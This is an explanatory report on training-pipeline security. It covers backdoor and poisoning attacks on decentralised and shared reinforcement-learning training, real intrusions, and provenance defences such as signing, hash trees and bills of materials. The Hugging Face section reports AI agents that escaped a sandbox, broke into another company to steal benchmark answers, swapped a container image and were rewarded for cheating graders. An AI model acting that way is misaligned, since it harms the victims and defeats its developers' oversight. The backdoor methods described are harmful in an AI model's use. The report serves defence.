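*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor while controlling only one middle stage of a model. The researchers split a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and gave the attacker the second, which never handles readable text. The attacker first trained a private copy of the model, changing only the second stage, to answer dangerous requests that included the word "SUDO". During the shared training, the attacker added a tenth of the resulting weight change every 25 steps.

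The finished model answered 94 percent of unsafe prompts that included the trigger, and still answered more than 60 percent after further safety training. Adding the whole change at the start was much less effective, because safety training erased it. The gradual version barely affected the validation loss, so a guarantee that undetected attacks raise the loss only slightly does not protect against it.

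In the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis let outsiders hold only middle stages and kept the first and last on its own machines. This protects the text and the loss calculation, but the backdoor experiment shows that an attacker who controls only a middle stage can still insert a backdoor. The attacker in that experiment was the only worker holding its stage. An attack would have been harder in the Pluralis run, because several workers held copies of each stage and regularly averaged part of their weights.

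*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes how the project screened its 330 contributor machines. An admission service checked each machine's speed and identity and verified that it ran an unmodified program. Machines that passed received short-lived credentials, which the service could refuse to renew. Once a machine had joined, however, the operator had no direct way to confirm that it was doing its work. A contributor who controls the machine may also be able to fake the program check unless the check uses hardware attestation.

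### Attacks through shared answers

In shared reinforcement learning, participants exchange written answers instead of weights. A common method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each question and gives each one the advantage

*A* = (*r* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

where *r* is its reward. Training then makes every word of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that have nothing to do with the score.

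Suppose a group has 12 answers, three of them from an attacker. All three of the attacker's answers are correct, as are three of the other nine. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1. If the attacker's answers all begin with the same odd phrase, that phrase receives the same advantage as the arithmetic that follows it.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested four attacks on 1.5-billion-parameter models, with a quarter of participants malicious. In the first, honest participants' models were putting a planted phrase in almost all their answers within about 40 rounds. In the second, about 90 percent of answers included the claim that 2 + 2 = 5. In the third, a coding test, more than half the programs imported a library that an attacker could own. The fourth taught models to write answers more than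 twice as long as necessary, which would raise the cost of running them.

One defence rejects an answer if any word falls outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. This stopped the planted phrase and the library, but not the false sum or the long answers. Another defence uses a 14-billion-parameter model as a judge. It accepted only 1.5 percent of the answers with false sums and 3.8 percent of those with the phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of good solutions. It couldn't stop the long answers either, so a simple length limit would be more useful against them.

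In *Import AI 409*, Clark (2025) reported the launch of INTELLECT-2, which used Prime Intellect's TOPLOC method to check answers from untrusted contributors. The contributor's machine records a compact fingerprint of the model's activations as it generates an answer. A checker then runs the finished text through the same model and compares fingerprints, allowing for rounding differences. This is faster than generating the answer again because the checker can process all the words at once.

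A matching fingerprint is good evidence that the contributor used the right model, so checking it catches anyone who substitutes a smaller one. But a dishonest contributor could write an answer by hand, run it through the right model and record a valid fingerprint. The checker therefore also needs to test whether the model would plausibly have generated those words.

### Fake identities and cheap work

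Robust aggregation works only if the share of malicious accounts stays below a limit, and one person can open many accounts. If 50 honest clients take part, an attacker with 50 accounts can decide the median. Requiring expensive hardware raises the cost of extra accounts only if each account has to do separate work, which is why Gauntlet gives participants different data and looks for copying. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 distinct participants by their blockchain identifiers, but they couldn't tell from these whether two accounts had the same owner.

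In projects that pay for contributions, many participants who cheat want the reward for as little work as possible and have no interest in harming the model. They may resubmit an old update, for example, which mostly wastes a place in the average. In pipeline-parallel training, however, such shortcuts can do as much damage as sabotage. Sending zeros takes the least work, and it did the most damage in the SENTINEL experiments.

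Payment rules can ease or worsen both problems. A project that pays for every accepted update rewards people for opening more accounts. Holding back part of the payment until later checks finish gives contributors something to lose, but it also makes honest contributors wait for their money.

### Proof of work and proof of data

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
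| Repeating a training step | The result follows from the stated weights, data and code | Poison in the stated data |
| TOPLOC-style fingerprint | The named model processed the text | Hand-written or misleading answers |
| Scoring an update | The update improves the model on the test text | A backdoor with a rare trigger |
| Comparing signals with recent ones | Nothing looks unusual | Gradual changes |
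| Checking the contributor's program | The expected program was present | A faked check |

Only the first check proves that a participant carried out a training step as specified. As in a developer's own cluster, rounding differences complicate the check, and it takes too much compute to run on every step. It therefore covers only a sample of steps and can miss a short attack.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, argue that checking 10 percent can be enough when combined with other measures. Their system chooses one trainer at random for each step, reduces the chance of choosing trainers it has caught cheating, and relies on honest training to gradually remove backdoors that the checks miss. They prove that under these conditions the attacker's chance of success falls towards zero.

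The proof depends heavily on how quickly honest training removes a backdoor. Suppose an attacker gets 20 percent of the steps and needs ten to plant a backdoor. If honest steps leave partial progress intact, the attacker needs 50 training steps on average, ignoring the spot checks. If each honest step erases all progress, the average is about 12 million steps. Earlier experiments on language models found that backdoors often faded slowly, so a cautious project should plan for a number closer to 50. The attacker also must not know when training will end, or it could poison the last few steps. A project with a public schedule should therefore run the final stretch on its own machines.

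Repeating a training step can't show that the data was harmless, because an update computed correctly from a poisoned document will still match. In ordinary federated learning the server can't even repeat the step, since the data never leaves the client. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B avoided that problem by using public web datasets, which let others see what contributors should have trained on. But those datasets can contain poisoned documents that curation missed, and a contributor who trains on them as instructed will pass every check in the table.

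## Documented compromises of training code, dependencies and data stores

Intruders have repeatedly broken into the software, machines and data stores that developers use to train models. In seven well-documented cases between December 2022 and October 2026, they mostly took credentials, data or computing power. Only one victim confirmed interference with its training runs, which one of its own interns had carried out.

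### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to break into part of its production systems. The company's servers open uploaded datasets automatically, and the intruder exploited flaws in that process to run commands on a server, collect credentials and reach several internal clusters over a weekend.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company discovered the intrusion with help from a language model that sorts its security alerts. Staff then had AI agents reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of days. The intruder was also a system of AI agents. Hugging Face couldn't tell which model the agents used, but thought it might be a hosted model with its restrictions bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

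On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible for the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could exploit security flaws, and had turned off some safeguards for the test. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way online, inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to get them.

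OpenAI's account changed over the next five weeks. The company first named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". On July 28, it said the second model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, attributes most of the intrusion to that prototype. It traces the problem back to training runs in May, when agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server and found ways to reach the internet.

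OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. One of its teams saw some of this activity in late May. On June 27, responders traced a suspicious network scan to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

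The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also edited one private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents had found credentials that allowed changes to 14 users' repositories, but they wanted test answers, and poisoning a dataset wouldn't have helped them get any.

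The agents came closer to altering a pipeline inside OpenAI. They replaced a trusted container image (a packaged copy of the software that a job starts from) in the company's internal cache with one they controlled. Any job that loaded the replacement would have run their code, but OpenAI found no sign that any job did.

OpenAI's investigators also found that training had probably made the behaviour worse. During a run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and the rewards reinforced this. One agent, assigned to recreate a software package, obtained the original through a flaw in the test setup, submitted a copy and earned a high reward. OpenAI says such training may have made the prototype more likely to use similar methods in July. No outsider had tampered with those tasks, so the strongest evidence in this case suggests that graders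 that rewarded cheating changed the model.

### Packages that carried malicious code

A dependency is software that another program needs in order to run. Training code often has hundreds of them, and many install automatically from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages.

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the library through which an intruder later reached the data vendor Mercor. The first was released at 10:39 UTC (LiteLLM, 2026). The maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that their build process ran automatically, according to a summary in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

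FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the malicious code stole credentials and spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers. The second version included a file that ran every time Python started, even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM. A bug made this code launch copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, whose staff then investigated. The security firm Integrity360 reports that the attackers also used stolen maintainer accounts to close the public warning and had a botnet flood the discussion with spam.

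Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. The maintainers say about 40 minutes, but Integrity360's timeline shows PyPI blocking downloads at 13:38, three hours after the first release. Although the maintainers' figure is official, a team checking whether it installed a bad version should search its records for the full three hours, because this takes almost no extra effort.

The maintainers checked the last 20 versions of LiteLLM and found no sign of compromise. Users of the official Docker image were not affected because the image pins each dependency to a known version. By March 30, the project had a new build process and a clean release, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

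In December 2024, attackers also manipulated the automated build process of Ultralytics, which publishes the YOLO image-recognition models and the software for training them. They added a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the victim's processors to earn money for someone else, to two official releases. The miner was only in the finished packages, so reading the project's public source code would not have revealed it. Users soon noticed it, but days later the attackers published two more malicious versions with a publishing credential that still worked.

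In December 2022, an attacker got malicious code onto PyTorch users' machines without breaking into the project. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, needed a component called torchtriton that the project hosted on its own server. The attacker put a different package with the same name on PyPI, and the standard installer chose that one. Linux users who installed the nightly build with that installer between December 25 and 30 received code that collected passwords, access keys and other files. PyTorch's stable releases weren't affected, and the project renamed the component.

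The malicious code in all three packages could run on machines that train models, often with the same permissions as the person running the training. The known versions of this code stole credentials and files or mined cryptocurrency, but an attacker with that access could also change a data loader or overwrite a checkpoint.

### Exposed clusters and an intern

Ray is open-source software that divides a large computing job, such as training a model, among many machines. Its developers designed it for private networks, so by default it accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it. Many users nevertheless left it open to the internet.

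In March 2024, the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray servers since at least September 2023, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners, and the servers also gave them access to database passwords, cloud credentials and keys for AI services. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that the open interface was a flaw, saying Ray was working as designed. Some vulnerability scanners don't report disputed flaws, so users who relied on them may not have been warned.

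In November 2025, Oligo described a second wave of attacks on Ray clusters, in which attackers used hijacked clusters to find and infect others. The attackers limited their cryptocurrency miners to about 60 percent of a machine's capacity so owners would be less likely to notice. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, though many of them may never have been attacked.

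ShadowRay is useful evidence about what attackers want, because someone who can submit jobs to a training cluster can usually read and change the same files as its owner. For at least six months, the first group had enough access to some of these clusters to poison data or edit weights. Oligo warned that attackers could tamper with models this way, but it documented only mining and credential theft.

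The only confirmed interference with training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's training jobs. Anonymous posts claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. In November it sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

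According to the anonymous posts, he had altered shared code and made other people's jobs fail. This sabotage is easier to notice than a backdoor, because researchers will investigate a job that keeps crashing. Someone with the same access who wanted to plant a behaviour would have tried to keep the jobs running normally.

### Fireworks and its customers' data

Fireworks AI runs and fine-tunes open models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. The intruder had reached settings for customers' evaluation jobs, which contained passwords and keys. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the company initially said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

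On November 9, Fireworks revised that account. The intruder had also seen billing information and, for a limited number of customers, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In a second breach, on October 24, an intruder used a compromised cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorized job. A person familiar with the matter told Claims Journal that this breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. Fireworks detected it the same day, according to 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026).

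Three customers have since linked breaches of their own to Fireworks.

| Customer | What the intruder reached | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor, a coding tool | Coding-agent logs, then internal tools and archived source code | Logs from fewer than 0.05 percent of users |
| Notion, a workspace app | Transcripts of AI chats | Fewer than 1 percent of workspaces |
| Uber | Drivers' license data | Cloud storage that Uber had set up for the vendor |

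The Notion figure comes from *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). David cautions that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three.

In the Cursor case, stolen training data led to a much wider breach. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of coding-agent logs, mostly from 2025, from users whose settings allowed training on their data. The intruder obtained the key and copied the logs. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that a few of the logs contained credentials the company had failed to remove. The intruder used them to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials there.

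On October 29, just over three weeks after the initial problem at a model-hosting company, the intruder used one of the stolen credentials to place a maliciously modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

Cursor had issued Fireworks a key that could only read the logs, so whoever stole it couldn't change them. A key that also allowed writing would have let the thief edit training data. Limiting a key to read-only access has no drawback when the vendor doesn't need to write, and this limit was probably the most useful poisoning control in the incident, although Cursor had no reason to think of it that way.

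Customers who kept datasets or partly trained models at Fireworks have less reassurance, because Fireworks' notices describe access to these files but don't establish whether anyone changed them. A customer can check a dataset against its own copy if it has one. Otherwise, it would have to look for other evidence or repeat the fine-tuning from data it trusts.

### Theft compared with poisoning

| Incident | Way in | What the intruder took or did | How it came to light | Confirmed change to a model or training set |
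| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Package with a copied name | Credentials and files | PyTorch learned of the package after five days | None |
| ShadowRay, 2023–2025 | Ray servers open to the internet | Computing power, credentials | Security researchers | None |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Intern's own access | Disrupted training jobs | Internal investigation | Interference with research training |
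| Ultralytics, 2024 | Automated build process | Computing power | Users noticed the miner | None |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Probably a scanner in the build process | Credentials | A crash caused by a bug | None |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Malicious dataset | Credentials, code, private data | AI-assisted monitoring | None |
| Fireworks, 2026 | Internal credentials, then a cloud provider | Credentials, datasets, incomplete weights | Fireworks noticed the misuse | None |

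Intruders took or could reach credentials in five of the seven cases, and none of the seven led to a confirmed backdoor. The malicious models that security firms have found on public hubs mostly fit this pattern, since they were built to steal passwords or take over computers.

One explanation is that poisoning is rare because theft pays better. Fireworks attributes its first breach to a group that resells stolen access to language models. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google investigators have seen such groups run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. Someone who poisons a dataset has to wait for the developer to train on it and release the model, then find a way to profit from the result, so most criminals have no reason to try. A government or a competitor might, but these cases are weak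 evidence about them because most of the known intruders wanted money.

The other explanation is that victims seldom detect poisoning. Several of these attacks came to light because they disrupted something. The malware in LiteLLM crashed a computer, the miners used up processor time, and OpenAI's agents had already caused an outage two weeks before the alert that exposed them. A few hundred altered records in a dataset would cause none of these disruptions. Investigators also tend to look for stolen credentials first, because their logs show who used each one.

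Disclosure rules add to the imbalance. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general because US states require companies to report the theft of certain personal data. Those laws don't require a developer to report that someone edited its training set, so a poisoning attack might stay private even if the developer discovers it.

Suppose victims detect and disclose only 2 percent of poisoning attacks by intruders. The chance that none became public would be 82 percent if there had been 10 attacks, 13 percent if there had been 100, and under 2 percent if there had been 200. The 2 percent figure is invented, but under any similar assumption, the lack of confirmed cases is good evidence against hundreds of attacks and almost no evidence against ten.

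A victim's report of no tampering is also only as reliable as its means of checking. Hugging Face's repositories keep a history of changes, so its staff could look for unexpected edits. LiteLLM's maintainers had a limited number of releases to inspect. A company that keeps its training data in ordinary cloud storage, with no earlier copy or recorded hashes, may have nothing to compare the data with.

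Both explanations are probably partly right. The ShadowRay attackers could have tampered with models for months but apparently preferred to mine cryptocurrency, which is fairly good evidence that ordinary criminals aren't interested in poisoning. But the seven cases provide little evidence about patient attackers who want to avoid attention. A threat model can reasonably rank theft as more likely than poisoning, but it should still include poisoning despite the lack of confirmed cases.

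After any intrusion, a team should list the datasets, code and checkpoints that the intruder could have changed, and compare each with a copy from before the intrusion. Replacing stolen credentials shuts the intruder out but leaves any altered data in place. If the team trained a model during the intrusion, it should also delay releasing that model until it has checked the model's inputs.

### The claim that poisoning is already happening

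The eight-nation guidance of March 2026 states that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but its case study is too vague for outsiders to check. The issuing agencies may have evidence they can't publish, which would be a reason to take the warning seriously, but outsiders can't use it to estimate how common the attacks are.

Public evidence supports the weaker claim that people have deliberately published material that could mislead models, and that some of it, including Pravda articles and pages from crawler traps, has reached Common Crawl. It is harder to establish whether the Pravda network was targeting training data or human readers.

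There is much less evidence that poisoning has changed a model in public use. The clearest example is still Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, where the cause and the effect were both easy to see. To prove the same of a modern language model, an investigator would need to find the poisoned items, show that they were in the training set, and show that the behaviour disappears after retraining without them. Few people outside the developer have the training data or the computing power to do this.

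## Signatures, provenance records and bills of materials

After a break-in, a team can tell whether anyone altered its training data only if it has an earlier record to compare it with. The simplest record is a hash, which shows whether a file has changed. A signature shows who vouched for the file, an attestation shows which step produced it from which inputs, and a bill of materials lists all the parts of a system. Together, these records let a team trace a model back to its sources, but a model with perfect records may still contain a backdoor.

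### From hashes to attestations

The SHA-256 hash function turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can replace both the file and its listed hash leaves no mismatch.

A publisher can sign a file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker can't sign a new hash without the private key, but stealing it would let them sign any file.

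An attestation is a signed statement about a step in the pipeline. For the company with the comment filter, it might state that a training job ran a certain version of the code on a dataset with a given hash and produced a model with its own hash. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) says that an attestation for training should cover the data, the code and its settings, the software environment, the hardware, and the logs of the run.

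They also propose an automatic gate that reads these statements before a model enters a trusted system. In their example, a checkpoint from a public hub doesn't identify its signer and is in a format that can run code, so the gate quarantines it until someone repackages it or supplies the missing evidence. They have not yet tested the gate.

### Finding one altered record

A dataset manifest is an inventory of training data. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that the manifest list each source's version, origin, hash and token count, along with every transformation the developer applied. The coalition also wants a tamper-evident record of each source's share of the training mix, because someone who changes those shares can bias the model without editing any documents.

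One hash for a whole dataset shows that something changed but not where. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, can locate the change. Suppose the company has eight labeled comments. It hashes each comment, joins the hashes of comments 1 and 2 and hashes the result, and does the same for the other pairs. It then pairs and hashes the new hashes in the same way until one hash, the root, remains, and signs the root.

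Later, someone changes the label on comment 7. The company rebuilds the tree and compares it with the original from the top down.

| Hashes compared | Result | Comments that may have changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Different | 1–8 |
| Comments 1–4 and 5–8 | Only the second differs | 5–8 |
| Comments 5–6 and 7–8 | Only the second differs | 7–8 |
| Comment 7 and comment 8 | Only comment 7 differs | 7 |

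The search took three steps below the root. It would take 16 steps for the company's full set of 50,000 comments and 33 for K2's 7.75 billion web documents. But the company has to read all the data again to rebuild the tree, and it needs the original tree as well as the signed root.

A hash tree also gives a short proof that a record belongs to the dataset. To prove that comment 7 belongs, the company supplies the hash of comment 8 and the combined hashes for comments 5–6 and for comments 1–4. Anyone can then hash comment 7, combine the result with the supplied hashes in the right order, and check that the final hash matches the signed root.

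The tree can expose an image that someone swaps after the publisher has listed its hash, but not a false label or a vandalized Wikipedia article that predates the tree, because the signed root already includes it. This is why the eight-nation guidance from NCSC New Zealand warns that verification covers integrity only "against the source".

According to the guidance, newer tools are expected to record every change to a dataset since its creation. Such a record might begin when the labeler saves an answer, so it would show a manager's later edits to the labels. But if the labeler had entered a false answer, the record would show it as the original.

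### How model signing works

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that users of open models have to take publishers' claims on trust, and that attackers already exploit this. As first steps, the position paper proposes signing models and committing to training data in a way that allows later proofs about it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing software writes a manifest with the path and hash of every file in the model's folder. The publisher can sign with an ordinary key, but OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a set of open-source tools and services that removes the need to guard a long-term key.

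With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and creates a temporary key pair. Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to the publisher's identity. The publisher signs the manifest and sends the signature to a public append-only log. After that, the publisher no longer needs the private key. The log returns a hash-tree proof that it contains the entry.

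A transparency log lets publishers spot signatures they didn't make. It also lets users confirm that they received the same version as everyone else, which makes it harder for a hub to give one customer a tampered copy. The log doesn't stop anyone from signing a malicious model.

Reading and hashing the files takes most of the time. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the process on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory.

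| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash and sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 2.8 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

Time rose much faster than size once the files no longer fitted in memory. Checking a signature also requires hashing the files, but the rest takes only about 6 milliseconds. Even 32 minutes is negligible compared with the training time for a model of that size.

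The first stable version of the signing software came out in April 2025, and version 1.1 followed in October. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a July interview, working group lead Mihai Maruseac said version 1.2 would come soon. Version 2 is meant to put all the attestations about a model into one file, since a model that has gone through many steps could otherwise come with dozens. The group hasn't settled on a format. In its first proposal, each attestation is one line of text, so someone could delete an inconvenient line.

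### Many unsigned models and few checks

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's model hub Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload. On Hugging Face, publishers can sign their changes with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2 percent of models used this. The Python package index dropped a similar option in 2023 because few people used it and many of the signatures were impossible to verify.

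A signature protects only users who check it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking at download is still a manual step. This is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that code using flagged models lacked origin checks. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will eventually verify a model before loading it, which would protect users who don't know about signing.

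Automatic signing at upload shows which account uploaded a file, but not who was using the account. An intruder with a stolen access token could get a valid signature, and researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens in 2023. An impostor could also get a valid signature for malware uploaded from their own account. Checking the signature is therefore useful only if the user knows which identity to expect.

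### Files outside the signature

Publishers often sign a model's weights but not the scripts and templates around them. Arif and colleagues changed models' answers by altering a wrapper and its settings file. They say that signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent their attack, but that open hubs rarely do this because people expect to edit templates and settings.

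Signatures leave a larger gap for quantized models. The developer may sign the original weights, but many people run a smaller version that someone else made. That person can sign the smaller file too, but the signature doesn't show that the file was faithfully converted from the original. A user could check by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, if the publisher recorded every setting.

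Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them, but none recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. The GGUF format has no field for this, so the omission is partly due to the format rather than carelessness.

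These settings matter because they affect rounding. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition and round once, while others round after each operation. This difference can change which scale the software chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the bytes in the file. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced none of the files in the most common 4-bit format using only the published information. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precise quantization recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

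The fix looks simple. One compiler setting made the output identical on every platform tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06 percent. Publishers could adopt it and release their calibration data with the model. That would expose a dishonest converter, but not a backdoor in the original weights, because a faithful conversion will contain it too.

### SLSA levels for training

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), now at version 1.2, grades how trustworthy the record of a software build is. Google (2023) proposed applying it to models by treating training as a build and training data as a dependency. The requirements below come from SLSA's Build track, and the last column applies them to training.

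| Level | Requirement | What it would mean for a training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | No record |
| 1 | A record of how the build happened | Catches honest mistakes, such as using the wrong code version; easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | Exposes changes to the model after training |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps the signing key away from them | Makes tampering during training much harder for insiders and other customers |

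Level 3 would help against someone who interferes with a colleague's job from outside. It wouldn't help against malicious loss code that reviewers had approved, or against a poisoned dataset, because the record would correctly list either one as an input.

Getting large training runs to level 3 is also difficult. Google said in 2023 that existing SLSA platforms suited only training without specialized processors. According to the abstract of an October 2026 talk published by OpenSSF (2026), AI models remain outside SLSA and similar frameworks, with gaps that include unsigned models and unverifiable training environments. A working draft of SLSA adds separate tracks for the build environment and for dependencies, which would cover more of what a training job loads.

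### What an AI bill of materials contains

Two formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI. CycloneDX added machine learning models in version 1.5 in 2023, and version 1.7 came out in October 2025. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has one profile for AI models and another for datasets. The dataset profile includes fields for how the data was collected and processed, and SPDX can link a model to the data used to train or test it.

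A CycloneDX inventory for the comment filter might include these two entries, with invented names and shortened hashes:

```json
"components": [
  {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "comment-filter",
    "version": "2.1",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c41…" }],
    "pedigree": {
      "ancestors": [
        { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "small-base" }
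      ]
    },
    "modelCard": {
      "modelParameters": {
        "datasets": [{ "ref": "comments-2026-10" }]
      }
    }
  },
  {
    "type": "data",
    "bom-ref": "comments-2026-10",
    "name": "Labeled comments, October 2026",
    "supplier": { "name": "Example Labeling Ltd" },
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "51b7e0…" }]
  }
]
```

The first entry names the base model and points to the dataset, and the second names the labeling company. A reader can confirm that a file matches its hash, but not that the dataset was used to train the model. Sharif makes the same criticism of both formats in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, saying that they document a model's lineage without cryptographic proof. Signing the inventory would at least show who wrote the claim and make that person answerable for it.

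Most public models come without even an unverified claim about what they were built from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6 percent listed a base model and 7.1 percent listed a training dataset. A model that lists no base model may not have one, but every trained model has training data.

### Proving which data trained a model

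*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current methods can't efficiently link a statement about training data to the resulting model. Researchers have tried several approaches, which differ in overhead and in how much secret information the developer must reveal.

A cryptographic commitment is the least compute-intensive way to prove what a dataset contains. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a hash tree that hides its contents, so a developer can publish the root and later prove that a particular document was or wasn't in the dataset without revealing any others. Building a tree of 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. At the same rate, building a tree for K2's web documents would take about two hours, though the researchers' implementation ran out of memory beyond 100 million entries.

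A commitment has two weaknesses. The developer may commit to one dataset and train on another, in which case the proofs don't apply to the data the model was trained on. The tree also matches only exact copies, so a developer who had added a space to a document could truthfully prove that the original wasn't in the set.

In a proof of training, the developer gives a verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier repeats parts of the run. This resembles a team's spot checks on its own cluster and has the same rounding problems, but it requires showing the data to an outsider. A developer might accept a regulator as the verifier but wouldn't accept a competitor.

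Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that disclosure by showing that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but they are very slow to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, although checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. At that rate, a fine-tuning job of 43 steps would take almost 11 hours to prove, and a 32-billion-parameter language model is 3,200 times larger than the image model. Meiklejohn and colleagues conclude that no such system has yet worked for large models at a reasonable cost.

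Trusted hardware is a more practical candidate than zero-knowledge proofs. A protected part of the processor signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. This should take far less computation because the processor still does the ordinary calculation. *Atlas* (2025), a research framework unrelated to MITRE's catalogue, combines such hardware with public logs to record a model's whole lifecycle. Users have to trust the chip's maker, and a flaw in the chip could make false statements look genuine.

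Any of the last three methods could expose a developer who lied about the training data. But a model would still pass all three if its developer was honest about the data and 250 of the documents were poisoned.

### Legal and official demands

NCSC New Zealand advises organizations to require an AI bill of materials, or equivalent documentation, from suppliers and to maintain one themselves. This advice is not binding, so a supplier can refuse to provide the documentation unless its contract requires it.

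Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has legally required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rule took effect. In the Commission's template, developers name their main public datasets and the top 10 percent of scraped domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is less.

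The summary mainly helps copyright holders. It could confirm that a model was trained on a large propaganda site, but if an attacker spread 250 pages over small sites, those sites would probably fall below the cutoff. The summary also doesn't have to include hashes, so nobody can use it to check a file.

Governments are also working on what an inventory must contain. In August 2025, CISA published a draft update to the minimum contents for software inventories that added a hash for each component. The G7 cybersecurity working group set out a shared vision for AI inventories the same year. For training security, the most valuable required fields would be the dataset's hash and supplier, because an investigator needs both to trace a bad batch.

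### Objections and the case for recall

A fair criticism is that a malicious supplier will lie in its records and an honest one may leave things out. Developers also treat their data sources and mixing proportions as trade secrets. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor, so a buyer may trust a dangerous model because its records are in order. Meiklejohn and colleagues share some of this concern and warn that badly designed records could become a box-ticking exercise.

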